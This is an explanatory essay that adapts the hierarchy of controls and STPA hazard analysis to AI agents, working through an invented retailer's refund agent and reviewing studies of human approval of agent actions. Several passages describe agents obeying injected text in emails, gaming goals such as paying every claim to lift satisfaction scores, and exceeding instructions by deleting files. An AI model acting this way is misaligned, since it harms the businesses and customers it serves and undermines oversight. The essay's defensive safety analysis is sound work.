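# Replacing AI agents with fixed, rule-based automation as a first safety measure

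## The hierarchy of controls and what can replace an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a learned model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Fixed automation is software whose behaviour people specify in rules or code, such as a script, a form with checks, or the logic in a machine's controller. An organisation planning to give an agent a task can ask whether fixed automation would do the job instead, and treat that replacement as a safety measure.

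The case for first asking whether rule-based automation could replace an AI agent comes from occupational safety. Under the hierarchy of controls, safety professionals try to remove or replace a hazard before they put a guard around it, and they rely on rules and training only for the danger that remains. They usually apply the hierarchy to chemicals and machinery, so it needs some adapting for software.

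*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), written for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm. A drum of solvent in a locked shed, for example, is a hazard but carries very little risk.

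### The five levels

The best-known version of the ranking is the inverted pyramid in *Hierarchy of Controls* by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. For example, a print shop might use solvent-based inks that give off harmful vapour.

Elimination removes the hazard at its source, which here means the shop gives up the work that needs those inks. Substitution replaces the source with something less hazardous that does the same job, and NIOSH gives plant-based ink as an example. An engineering control, such as an exhaust hood over the press, leaves the solvent in the building but keeps it away from the printers. Administrative controls change what people do. The manager rotates staff so that nobody spends a whole day at the press, limits who may enter the room, and trains everyone who does. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator for each printer,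 comes last.

Controls rank higher in the hierarchy when they depend less on what people do. NIOSH says that elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction". Plant-based ink gives off no solvent, however tired or inexperienced the printer is. A respirator protects only a printer who wears it correctly every time, and NIOSH warns that protective equipment and administrative controls both take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* also prefers engineering controls against carcinogens because they rely less on individual compliance. This argument rests on how the controls work, and whether injury records support it is a separate empirical question.

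The levels overlap. *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, points out that an exhaust system also needs training and periodic inspections, so a third-level measure depends on fourth-level ones. The difference is one of degree, since a neglected fan loses suction over months, while a forgotten respirator fails immediately. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* tells employers to combine controls where no single one is enough, and to use interim controls while they develop lasting ones. The hierarchy allows training but sets out which controls to try before relying on it.

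NIOSH says that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest measures at the design stage, but can be the hardest to fit into a process that is already running. For an AI agent, the design stage is the period before deployment, when nobody has yet reorganised their work around the agent.

### The three-step method of product safety

Guide 51 has a shorter ranking for product designers. The designer starts with inherently safe design, which means changing the product itself to eliminate hazards or reduce risks. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for end users comes last. A maker of printing presses would first try to build a press that runs on harmless ink, then enclose the rollers, then put a warning in the manual.

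ISO/IEC give a reason similar to NIOSH's. Protection built into a product is likely to last, whereas "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated", and users might not follow the instructions. They add that information for use must not replace the two earlier steps. An older edition of NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* connects the two schemes by noting that following the five levels normally leads to inherently safer systems. Elimination and substitution roughly correspond to inherently safe design, and engineering controls to guards.

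The two schemes differ at their lowest levels because one is written for employers and the other for designers. Employers can train and supervise their staff, but designers can't make sure that users read the manual once the product has shipped.

This difference matters for AI because the company that trains a model is seldom the one that deploys it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply the Guide 51 order to the most capable general-purpose models, starting with the training data. They argue that filtering dangerous material out of the data resembles inherently safe design because it acts before the model has learned anything. They add that the evidence so far suggests filtering can leave a model without knowledge of complex scientific domains but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*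 (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), also puts eliminating hazards first but acknowledges that the complexity of frontier AI may make this impossible. One of its examples is training on human preferences, which leaves some risk of harmful output.

Both works take the model as given, which is reasonable for a company whose product is the model. A business that only wants a task done can do without a learned model altogether, which ranks higher in the hierarchy than any data filtering by a developer. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, an article for workplace safety professionals, Sadowski (2025) makes a corresponding distinction between controls that the user's organisation can apply by redesigning work and controls that only the software's developers can apply. Choosing a different tool is among the controls available to the user's organisation.

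### Agents, learned components and fixed automation

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes AI agents as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions. For example, a retailer might want an agent to run its refund desk. The agent would read a customer's email, look up the order, decide whether to give a refund, and trigger the payment. Most of that chain, including the order database and the payment system, is ordinary software. The language model, which reads the email and picks the next action, is the part that makes it an agent.

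That model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data in training and nobody wrote it out. Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that the behaviour of such a component "is specified by means of data". In the simplest kind of training, developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and a search procedure adjusts the network to reduce the error between its outputs and the wanted ones. The search can stop at a mediocre solution, and the finished network may even get some of its training examples wrong. Sadowski prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" because it names a process, whereas "AI" can mean any software that seems to mimic people.

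Industrial plants have long used fixed automation. CISA and its partners give two examples, ladder logic and a class of safety instrumented systems. Ladder logic is a graphical language for programming the controllers that run machinery. Each line of the program, or rung, links a set of conditions to a result. For example, the motor runs if someone has pressed the start button, the guard door is closed, and nobody has pressed stop. If the motor does not start, a technician can read the rung to find out why. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by shutting a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high.

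The agencies file both examples under "non-machine-learning-based AI systems", so the label "AI" doesn't mark the boundary. Autonomy doesn't mark it either, because the pressure system acts with nobody watching, and Sadowski notes that a self-driving forklift could run on rigidly programmed algorithms. In practice, the agencies treat the two kinds of software very differently. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, and that any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation.

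### Why repeatable answers are not enough

Fixed automation does the same thing every time, but this alone does not make it safer than an AI agent. Language models often respond differently to the same input because, as CISA and its partners explain, their engineers usually build in randomness. If an engineer switches the randomness off, the refund agent will have exactly one reply to each possible email, and its tests will be easier to repeat. But the model is still a learned component, so its reply to one email is weak evidence about its reply to another that differs only by a comma.

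Rueß and Burton define a property that comes closer to what a tester would want. A network is locally ε-resilient at an input x if, for every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, its output for x′ equals or resembles its output for x, where d measures the distance between inputs. Unlike repeatability, which concerns only x, resilience covers all the inputs near x. Neural networks often lack it, because small perturbations of an input can change the output completely. Rueß and Burton had perception networks in mind, such as those in a car's emergency braking system. Resilience is harder to define for a refund desk, because it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between emails when adding the word "not" barely changes the text but should reverse the decision.

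Fixed automation can include randomness. For example, a script might give every refund a 2% chance of going to a clerk for a second look. The script is not deterministic, since two runs on the same refunds can select different ones. It is still fixed automation because anyone who reads code can find the 2%, confirm that nothing else depends on chance, and replay a run by reusing the number that starts the random sequence.

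Safety therefore depends on whether someone specified the behaviour beforehand and whether someone else can inspect the program against that specification. Determinism makes inspection easier. Rueß and Burton count it among the assumptions of traditional safety engineering, as the basis for testing, and they are right that a system is harder to test when the same input can produce different outputs. But they also report that certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before operation begins, and turning off a model's randomness does not provide one.

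People cannot always inspect hand-written code, either. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The investigators found potential race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which concurrent thread reads a sensor first, and concluded that the software was "untestable". They could not rule out unsafe control actions, so code like this would be a poor replacement for an agent.

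Some cases are borderline, such as a regression with four coefficients, which comes from data but which a person can read in a minute. Another is a script containing the rule "pay if under £30", written by an analyst at the retailer who found in last year's records that claims under £30 are hardly ever fraudulent. It seems right to count the script as fixed automation because, although the number came from data, a person wrote the rule and a colleague can dispute it. A network with millions of fitted weights is clearly a learned component.

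### Where common AI safeguards fall

People who deploy agents already have many safeguards to choose from. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists logging, kill switches, sandboxing and rate limits, among others, and ties each to principles such as accountability and safety. The hierarchy of controls instead sorts measures by how much they depend on someone remembering or obeying a rule. It is reasonable to adapt the hierarchy, since Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, describes the NIOSH pyramid as just one version of a flexible concept.

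| Safeguard | At the refund desk | Level | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not automating | Clerks go on handling refunds | Elimination of the agent's hazards | Managers keeping to the decision |
| A script | A program checks the date, price and return scan, then pays or passes the case to a clerk | Substitution | Correct and complete rules |
| Restricted permissions | The payment system rejects any request from the agent above £50 | Engineering control | Correct set-up of the agent's account |
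| A sandbox | The agent runs in an isolated environment with no route to other company systems | Engineering control | Isolation without gaps |
| Human approval | A clerk confirms each payment | Administrative control | The clerk's attention, case after case |
| A usage policy | A document forbids staff to let the agent handle injury claims | Administrative control | Staff knowing the rule and following it |
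| Staff training | Clerks learn to recognise the agent's typical mistakes | Administrative control | Memory, and the same staff staying on |

These placements come from the definitions of the levels, and nobody has measured them. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review of AI's dangers to workers, found that the literature on controlling these dangers is sparse and based mostly on opinion and experience.

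The table has no row for personal protective equipment because it has no clear counterpart in software. The closest is perhaps protection for the victim, such as an alert from the customer's bank. Health care researchers had a similar difficulty. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a comparison of incident investigations in mental health care, uses a version of the hierarchy that earlier studies had cut to three tiers: elimination and substitution together, then design controls, then administrative controls.

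Restricted permissions are the hardest measure to place in the hierarchy. NIOSH lists limiting access to hazardous machinery as an administrative control, which makes sense in a workshop, where a sign on a door works only if people obey it. A limit inside the payment system holds whatever the agent does, so it belongs with the engineering controls. If the retailer gives the agent no payment tool at all, the measure counts as elimination, but only for the hazard of the agent sending money. The retailer could instead write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions. Developers sometimes call that a guardrail, but it has the weakness of an administrative control because it works only as long as the model complies.

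Human approval also has two parts. The software creates a real barrier by holding the payment until the clerk clicks, but the value of that approval depends on the clerk, so the measure as a whole is administrative. Monitoring may not belong on any level by itself. Ziosi and colleagues observe that it mainly supports detection and escalation, and that its value depends on whether a warning prompts a timely response. Monitoring is part of an engineering control if the logs trigger an automatic cut-off, and administrative if someone has to read them first.

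Sandboxes seem to fit more clearly among engineering controls, provided that the agent cannot alter them. One of NIOSH's marks of a good engineering control is that users cannot modify or interfere with it, and the agent counts as a user of its sandbox.

### Elimination or substitution

Safety professionals could reasonably disagree about where the script belongs in the table. Sadowski discusses the swap under elimination, which he thinks is worth considering whenever a trained algorithm is unnecessary or performs no better than hard-coded software or humans. His example is a ventilation system that uses cameras and a trained vision model to increase the airflow or shut off dangerous machinery when someone walks into a restricted area. A laser curtain, or a door with a switch, might do that more safely. His article gives his own view and is not NIOSH policy. Under NIOSH's definitions, however,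 replacing the source of a hazard with a safer alternative is substitution.

Replacing the vision model with a door switch is both elimination and substitution. It eliminates the hazards that came from learning, such as a model that might fail to recognise some workers because its training images under-represented people like them. For the task as a whole, it substitutes one detector for another, since the machinery behind the door can still crush a hand and the switch can stick. Sadowski makes the same point about the reverse change in forklifts. When a trained algorithm replaces hard-coded software, the collision hazard stays the same but the risk changes.

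A refund script that reads only an order number and a return scan is not vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys text that it should have read as data. Its behaviour also won't change when a supplier updates a model. But it can still pay the wrong person. To eliminate the hazards of refunding, a retailer would have to stop giving refunds. Leaving refunds to clerks eliminates only the hazards of automation, since clerks make mistakes too.

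The label affects what the retailer has to do next. Elimination leaves nothing to check, but NIOSH tells employers to compare a substitute's potential new risks with the original ones, including how the substitute will combine with whatever else is in the workplace. A retailer that thinks of its script as elimination is likely to skip that comparison.

Replacing an AI agent also requires an alternative that can do the job. Rueß and Burton say engineers can return to "well-understood control techniques" when a safety concept for the AI version would cost too much or isn't available, provided the older technique performs well enough. They expected traditional methods to work for only a rather small class of systems, because learned components do best where a concise specification is hard to write, as in translation. Their examples are cars and spacecraft, which have to handle unpredictable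 conditions on the road or on the surface of an asteroid. A retailer, by contrast, has usually already written down its refund policy.

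## Evidence on which kinds of control work best

If NIOSH is right that controls work best when they depend least on people, workplaces that install safer equipment should have fewer injuries than workplaces that only train their staff. Researchers have tested this among loggers, nurses, metal workers and other workers. More recently, researchers have also measured how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes when its actions need their approval.

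### Injury records

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 100 studies of 120 safety measures, from searches that ended in July 2015. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces with and without a measure, before and after its introduction, and 54 followed injuries over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate. They grouped the measures by what each one tries to change: workers' attitudes, behaviour or fitness; the priority a work group gives to safety; or structural conditions such as laws, inspections and equipment.

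Most of the results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of injury with the measure by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the measure halved the odds. If the 95% interval includes 1, chance could explain the result.

| Measure | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls, pooled non-randomised comparisons, up to 12 months | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Safety needles, one randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
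| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Training and site visits for logging companies | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |
| Driver training for Swedish telephone repair workers | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Back-care classes for US postal workers | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) |
| Inspection and enforcement, pooled, one to three years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |

The two logging studies come close to a direct comparison of substitution and training, since both took place in West Virginia. Companies that bought the machines had far fewer injuries than the rest of the industry, while eight hours of training for company representatives, with site visits and incentives, made no measurable difference. But the companies chose whether to buy the machines, so the buyers may already have been richer or more careful. Another study tested both approaches to preventing cuts among young and inexperienced workers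 who open boxes. The odds ratio was 0.51 for a safer cutter and 0.91 for training, but neither result was statistically significant.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that safer equipment prevents fewer injuries when staff can keep using the old equipment. One hospital study recorded 51% fewer needlestick injuries after safety devices replaced conventional needles. At a Texas hospital where staff could still use the older devices, injuries fell by 22%. Mobile patient lifts had no effect at one medical centre, where the reviewers note that few staff took them up. A retailer that builds a refund script but leaves the AI agent running alongside it could lose protection in a similar way.

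Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially what they call passive controls, which work without a worker's "decision-to-use". The controlled studies of passive controls gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.31, a large effect. The studies that followed injuries over time fit the conclusion less well, averaging 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for controls that need a worker's action. The needle studies are better evidence than those two averages on whether passive controls work better.

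The review supports a distinction between measures that depend on each worker's decisions and measures that don't, but it does not test all five levels of the hierarchy. It counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it can't show whether replacing a hazard works better than putting a barrier around it. It found only two studies of administrative controls and rated that evidence insufficient. It also classes double surgical gloves and firefighters' uniforms, which both worked well, as engineering controls, although NIOSH would call them personal protective equipment.

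The reviewers found limited evidence that training, a low-ranked measure, has any effect, and *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* summarises a separate review of 17 construction studies in which safety training brought no significant fall in non-fatal injuries. But a low-ranked measure can work if the employer enforces it. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and were still low ten years later. This was one workplace with no comparison group, but a 93% fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

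### The objection from health care

Some health care researchers doubt that the ranking works outside industry. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examined 42 measures that clinical teams at four NHS hospitals had planned against hazards they found in their own work, such as missed sepsis and medication errors. Two of the researchers independently placed each measure on the NIOSH hierarchy, agreed on 85.7% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They classified one measure as substitution, six as engineering controls and 35 as administrative controls.

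Liberati and colleagues questioned the ranking rather than the teams' planning, arguing that each level groups very different measures together. "Training" covers both a lecture and an immersive simulation for a whole surgical team, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from each. The driving course in Sweden and the back-care classes for postal workers support this argument, since both count as training but only the driving course reduced injuries.

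They also argue that a measure's effect depends on how well it fits the hazard. If nurses miss sepsis because nobody taught them its less typical signs, teaching them addresses the cause, and new equipment might not. Finally, they argue that putting a measure into practice takes support from managers and respected clinicians, which the hierarchy doesn't cover. This is correct, but engineering controls need that support too, as the unused patient lifts showed.

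The study classified plans and did not measure outcomes, so it can't show that the administrative measures worked. Its case against the hierarchy rests on reasoning and on other people's studies of successful programmes. Liberati and colleagues would prefer a scheme without ranks, in which the strategy depends on the setting. They favour setting standards and controlling exposure to risk where staff can define the work precisely, and monitoring and adaptation where conditions keep changing. A refund desk with a written policy is closer to the first kind of setting than a hospital ward is, so their scheme gives some support to using a script there.

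The hierarchy remains in use in patient safety. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national training programme for NHS patient safety specialists, commissioned in 2023, in which teachers encouraged the specialists to use the hierarchy when choosing between actions. More than 650 people enrolled and 483 finished. Researchers also grade recommendations by the hierarchy, as in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*. This continued use does not show that the objections to the hierarchy are wrong. Liberati and colleagues accept a more modest use of it, as a set of prompts. They cite a brainstorming method that takes a team through the types of control one by one, and report that it increased the number and variety of options that teams proposed.

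### Human oversight before AI agents

Hardly any of the injury studies tested administrative controls, so they provide little evidence about human approval. The evidence on approval comes instead from research on how people work with software.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress an official's discretion to overrule the software, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it. The paper then compares these policies with research on whether people can provide this oversight.

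People mostly can't oversee automated systems reliably. They tend to defer to them, which psychologists call automation bias, so they overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. People also overrule these systems when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. There are exceptions, such as the staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of its errors.

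Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and leaving a junior official to take the blame. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. This order resembles the hierarchy of controls, although he drew on a different literature. His evidence mostly concerns software that gives an official a score or recommendation, whereas a clerk who supervises a refund agent approves or refuses a long run of similar requests.

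### How well people check agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful user would have approved them too, so neither figure is an error rate.

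To measure errors, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people.

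Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The true figure for developers at work could therefore be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher before approval became a reliable safeguard.

People did better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 such oversteps, or 40.3%. Some were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 allowed. They approved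 about a third of the rest, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

Yan had another group of 35 people set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 out-of-scope actions (66.8%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these participants saw a request only where they had chosen to be asked, and some were recruited in a later round that filled only this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. A "never" rule is an engineering control once the software enforces it, whereas under an "ask" rule a person still makes the decision.

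People are more likely to miss an agent's mistakes when there is no visible sign of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Many errors at a refund desk would also show no obvious sign, since a payment to the wrong customer looks much like any other payment on the clerk's screen.

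Approval requests may also give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on blanket approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involve both). For instance, a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

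Some recent evidence points to too little trust in AI advice rather than too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. People probably think more about advice on a single decision than about the fiftieth request of the afternoon. Even so, the result shows that automation bias has no single fixed rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In an experiment cited there, 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

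Better design might therefore help. The 12 participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned display, though this does not mean that they found more of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, against 3% of its requests to run a command. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous, but the figure shows that people read some of what they are asked to approve.

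Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, easily outperforming them. It caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Like an engineering control, the check works without anyone's attention. But it is a language model, so testing it has the same limits as testing any learned component.

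### How strong a presumption the ranking justifies

The evidence supports a presumption in favour of controls that work without a person's attention. The retailer should therefore consider a script, or a limit inside the payment system, before it relies on a clerk's approval at the refund desk. Anyone who prefers approval should have to show that it works there. The presumption is fairly strong because both injury records and experiments with software support it. The evidence for preferring one upper-level control over another is much weaker. Dyreborg and colleagues merged the upper levels, so their review gives no reason to think that a script is safer than an agent with a firm £50 limit. None of these studies compared a fixed program with an agent on the same task either, so the retailer needs its own figures to compare the two.

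The workplace review also supports OSHA's advice to combine controls. Programmes that combined controls tended to do better when one of them was an engineering control. A script that sends unusual cases to a clerk is one such combination.

It is easy to assume that approval works. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as

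P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average size of the harm. Under Srivastava and Sah's assumptions, P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a faulty output goes ahead, which for human approval is the share of errors the reviewer misses. They apply the formula to a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume, without data, that human approval and halt switches would have lowered P(H | F, A) to 0.15, and calculate that the loss would have been 83% smaller. Using the results from Anthropic's testers instead would give a value of 0.86, and using Yan's participants who approved every action would give 0.40.

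A measured catch rate could override the presumption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. The retailer could mix 60 wrong refunds into the clerks' normal queue over several weeks, including the last hour of a shift. If the clerks caught all 60, the retailer could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 5% of such errors (with no misses in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/n). The paper also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval, which would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on how many cases they close.

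Another reason to set the presumption aside is that the script may not fit the hazard. Suppose a customer returns a kettle and mentions in the email that it gave them an electric shock. A script that reads only the order number and the return scan would correctly pay the refund and close the case, and nobody would learn about the shock. If the retailer worries most about dangerous products, a trained clerk who reads the emails may protect customers better than the script, despite ranking lower. Volume matters too, because a manager who reviews five large refunds a week, each with the customer's history attached, has a much easier job than a clerk with hundreds of requests a day, and might well pass the test with planted errors.

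## Sorting an agent's hazards by where they come from

Before the retailer can choose between a script, a payment limit and a clerk's approval, it needs a list of what could go wrong at the refund desk, and why. Replacing the agent with a script would remove the hazards that come from the language model, but would leave those that come from the powers the retailer gives the agent, its refund policy or its records.

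### The refund desk

The retailer, an invented company, sells household goods online and takes refund requests by email. If a customer sends an item back within 30 days of delivery, the company's policy is to refund the card they paid with once the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

The retailer is considering an agent with five tools. The agent could read the shared inbox, look up any order, send a payment, reply to the customer, and edit or delete the record of a case. The retailer would give it the policy and instruct it to settle requests quickly and keep customers satisfied.

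### Listing the unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems where people, software and machines control one another. Many older methods focus on parts that can break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part worked (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). For example, a customer might email the retailer for a refund and dispute the same charge with the card company. The agent correctly pays the refund, the card company correctly reverses the charge, and the customer gets the money twice.

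*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI agents because their security risks often come from interactions between components. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) add that traditional hazard analysis methods suit systems that behave mostly deterministically and do not learn. An AI component can behave exactly as its training made it behave and still lead to harm.

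The analyst starts by listing losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome the retailer wants to avoid, such as paying money it doesn't owe or letting a stranger see a customer's address. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than Guide 51 does. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Fraudsters exist whatever the retailer does, so they are part of the surrounding conditions rather than a hazard. "The retailer has paid for goods it does not have" is a hazard, and the retailer can try to design its process to prevent it.

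Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. At the refund desk, a manager instructs the agent, and the agent gives commands to the payment system and the case records. The agent gets information from the order database, the warehouse scanner and the customers. Drawing the diagram can expose a gap. The scanner reads only the label on a parcel, so the agent cannot tell whether the kettle is inside.

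In the third step, the core of the method, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) sets out a table for analysts to fill in, with columns for a needed command that is not given, one that does harm when given, one that comes too early, too late or out of order, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long. The last column suits a brake or a valve better than a payment, which has no duration, so for a refund desk it makes sense to ask instead what happens if the agent repeats the action.

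| Action | Taken when it shouldn't be | Omitted | Mistimed | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a payment | The agent pays for an item that never came back | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing | The money leaves before the parcel arrives | The agent pays one claim twice |
| Reply to a customer | One customer receives another's address | A customer never learns why the claim failed | The agent promises a refund before checking the order | A customer gets two conflicting answers |
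| Delete a case record | The only report of a dangerous kettle disappears | The retailer keeps personal data for too long | The record goes while a dispute is still open | The agent goes on to delete other records |

JASA (2025), a Japanese industry association for embedded systems, advises analysts not to ask at this stage whether an unsafe action could really happen. Filling in the table fairly mechanically makes them less likely to overlook something. For example, they might otherwise dismiss the possibility that a refund agent deletes records, without noticing that it has a tool to do so. If an entry is plainly impossible, they can drop it and note the reason.

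In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the ways each unsafe action could come about, which STPA calls loss scenarios. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives a diagram of places to look, including flawed decision-making, wrong or missing information, late feedback and conflicting commands from another controller. For a payment on an item that never came back, the retailer might find four scenarios:

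- The customer's email contains text that the agent obeys as an instruction to pay.
- The customer is angry, and the agent pays because its instructions ask it to keep customers satisfied.
- A warehouse worker scans someone else's parcel against the order.
- A manager has changed the policy so that refunds go out when the courier collects the parcel, and the courier then loses it.

The finished list will have gaps. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that guarantees finding every hazard. They cite one study that applied STPA to an AI system and found it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This is weak evidence for choosing STPA over other structured methods, but a retailer whose alternative is an hour of brainstorming would probably do better with the table.

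### One test for each hazard

The retailer can now ask whether the hazard in each scenario would remain if a fixed program held the same permissions. A script that reads only the order number and the return scan would eliminate the first two scenarios, because it doesn't read the email or try to please anyone. The mistaken scan and the lost parcel would remain, because the script would pay in both cases.

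The test has to apply to scenarios because a single unsafe action can have several causes. Replacing a retailer's agent with a script would remove two of the four causes of refunds for items that were never returned. If the retailer asked only whether a script could issue such a refund, it would answer yes and might conclude that replacement was pointless.

Keeping the permissions the same matters too. A refund script usually needs less access than an agent, so replacing the agent often reduces access as well. If the hazards then shrink, the retailer can't tell which change caused it. It might have got much of the benefit by keeping the agent and removing its permission to delete records.

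Replacing an agent with a script can reduce a risk even where the hazard remains. Suppose the script's account has the right to delete case records, but no line of the script deletes anything. The hazard remains because a later edit could introduce a mistake, or an intruder could take over the account. But the risk is lower than with the agent, because the script can take only the actions a programmer wrote into it, while the agent can choose any of its tools at any point and in any order.

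Sorted this way, the hazards fall into four groups according to their source.

| Source | Examples at the refund desk | With a script holding the same permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The agent obeys text in an email, or treats identical claims differently | Mostly gone |
| Permissions | Money, records or addresses end up where they shouldn't | Still there, usually with a lower risk |
| A wrong rule | The policy counts the 30 days from the order date by mistake | Still there |
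| Bad data | The warehouse scans the wrong parcel | Still there |

### What comes from learning

Prompt injection is the clearest case of a hazard that comes from the language model itself. The model receives both its instructions and a customer's email as text, and it can mistake part of the email for an instruction. Better filters can reduce the risk, but they don't remove the hazard, because the model still receives both as text.

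Agents also vary between runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in its environment. Two customers who return identical kettles on the same day could get different answers. Turning off the randomness would address only the first of these causes.

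Specification gaming means meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. The refund agent could keep customer satisfaction scores high for a while by paying every claim.

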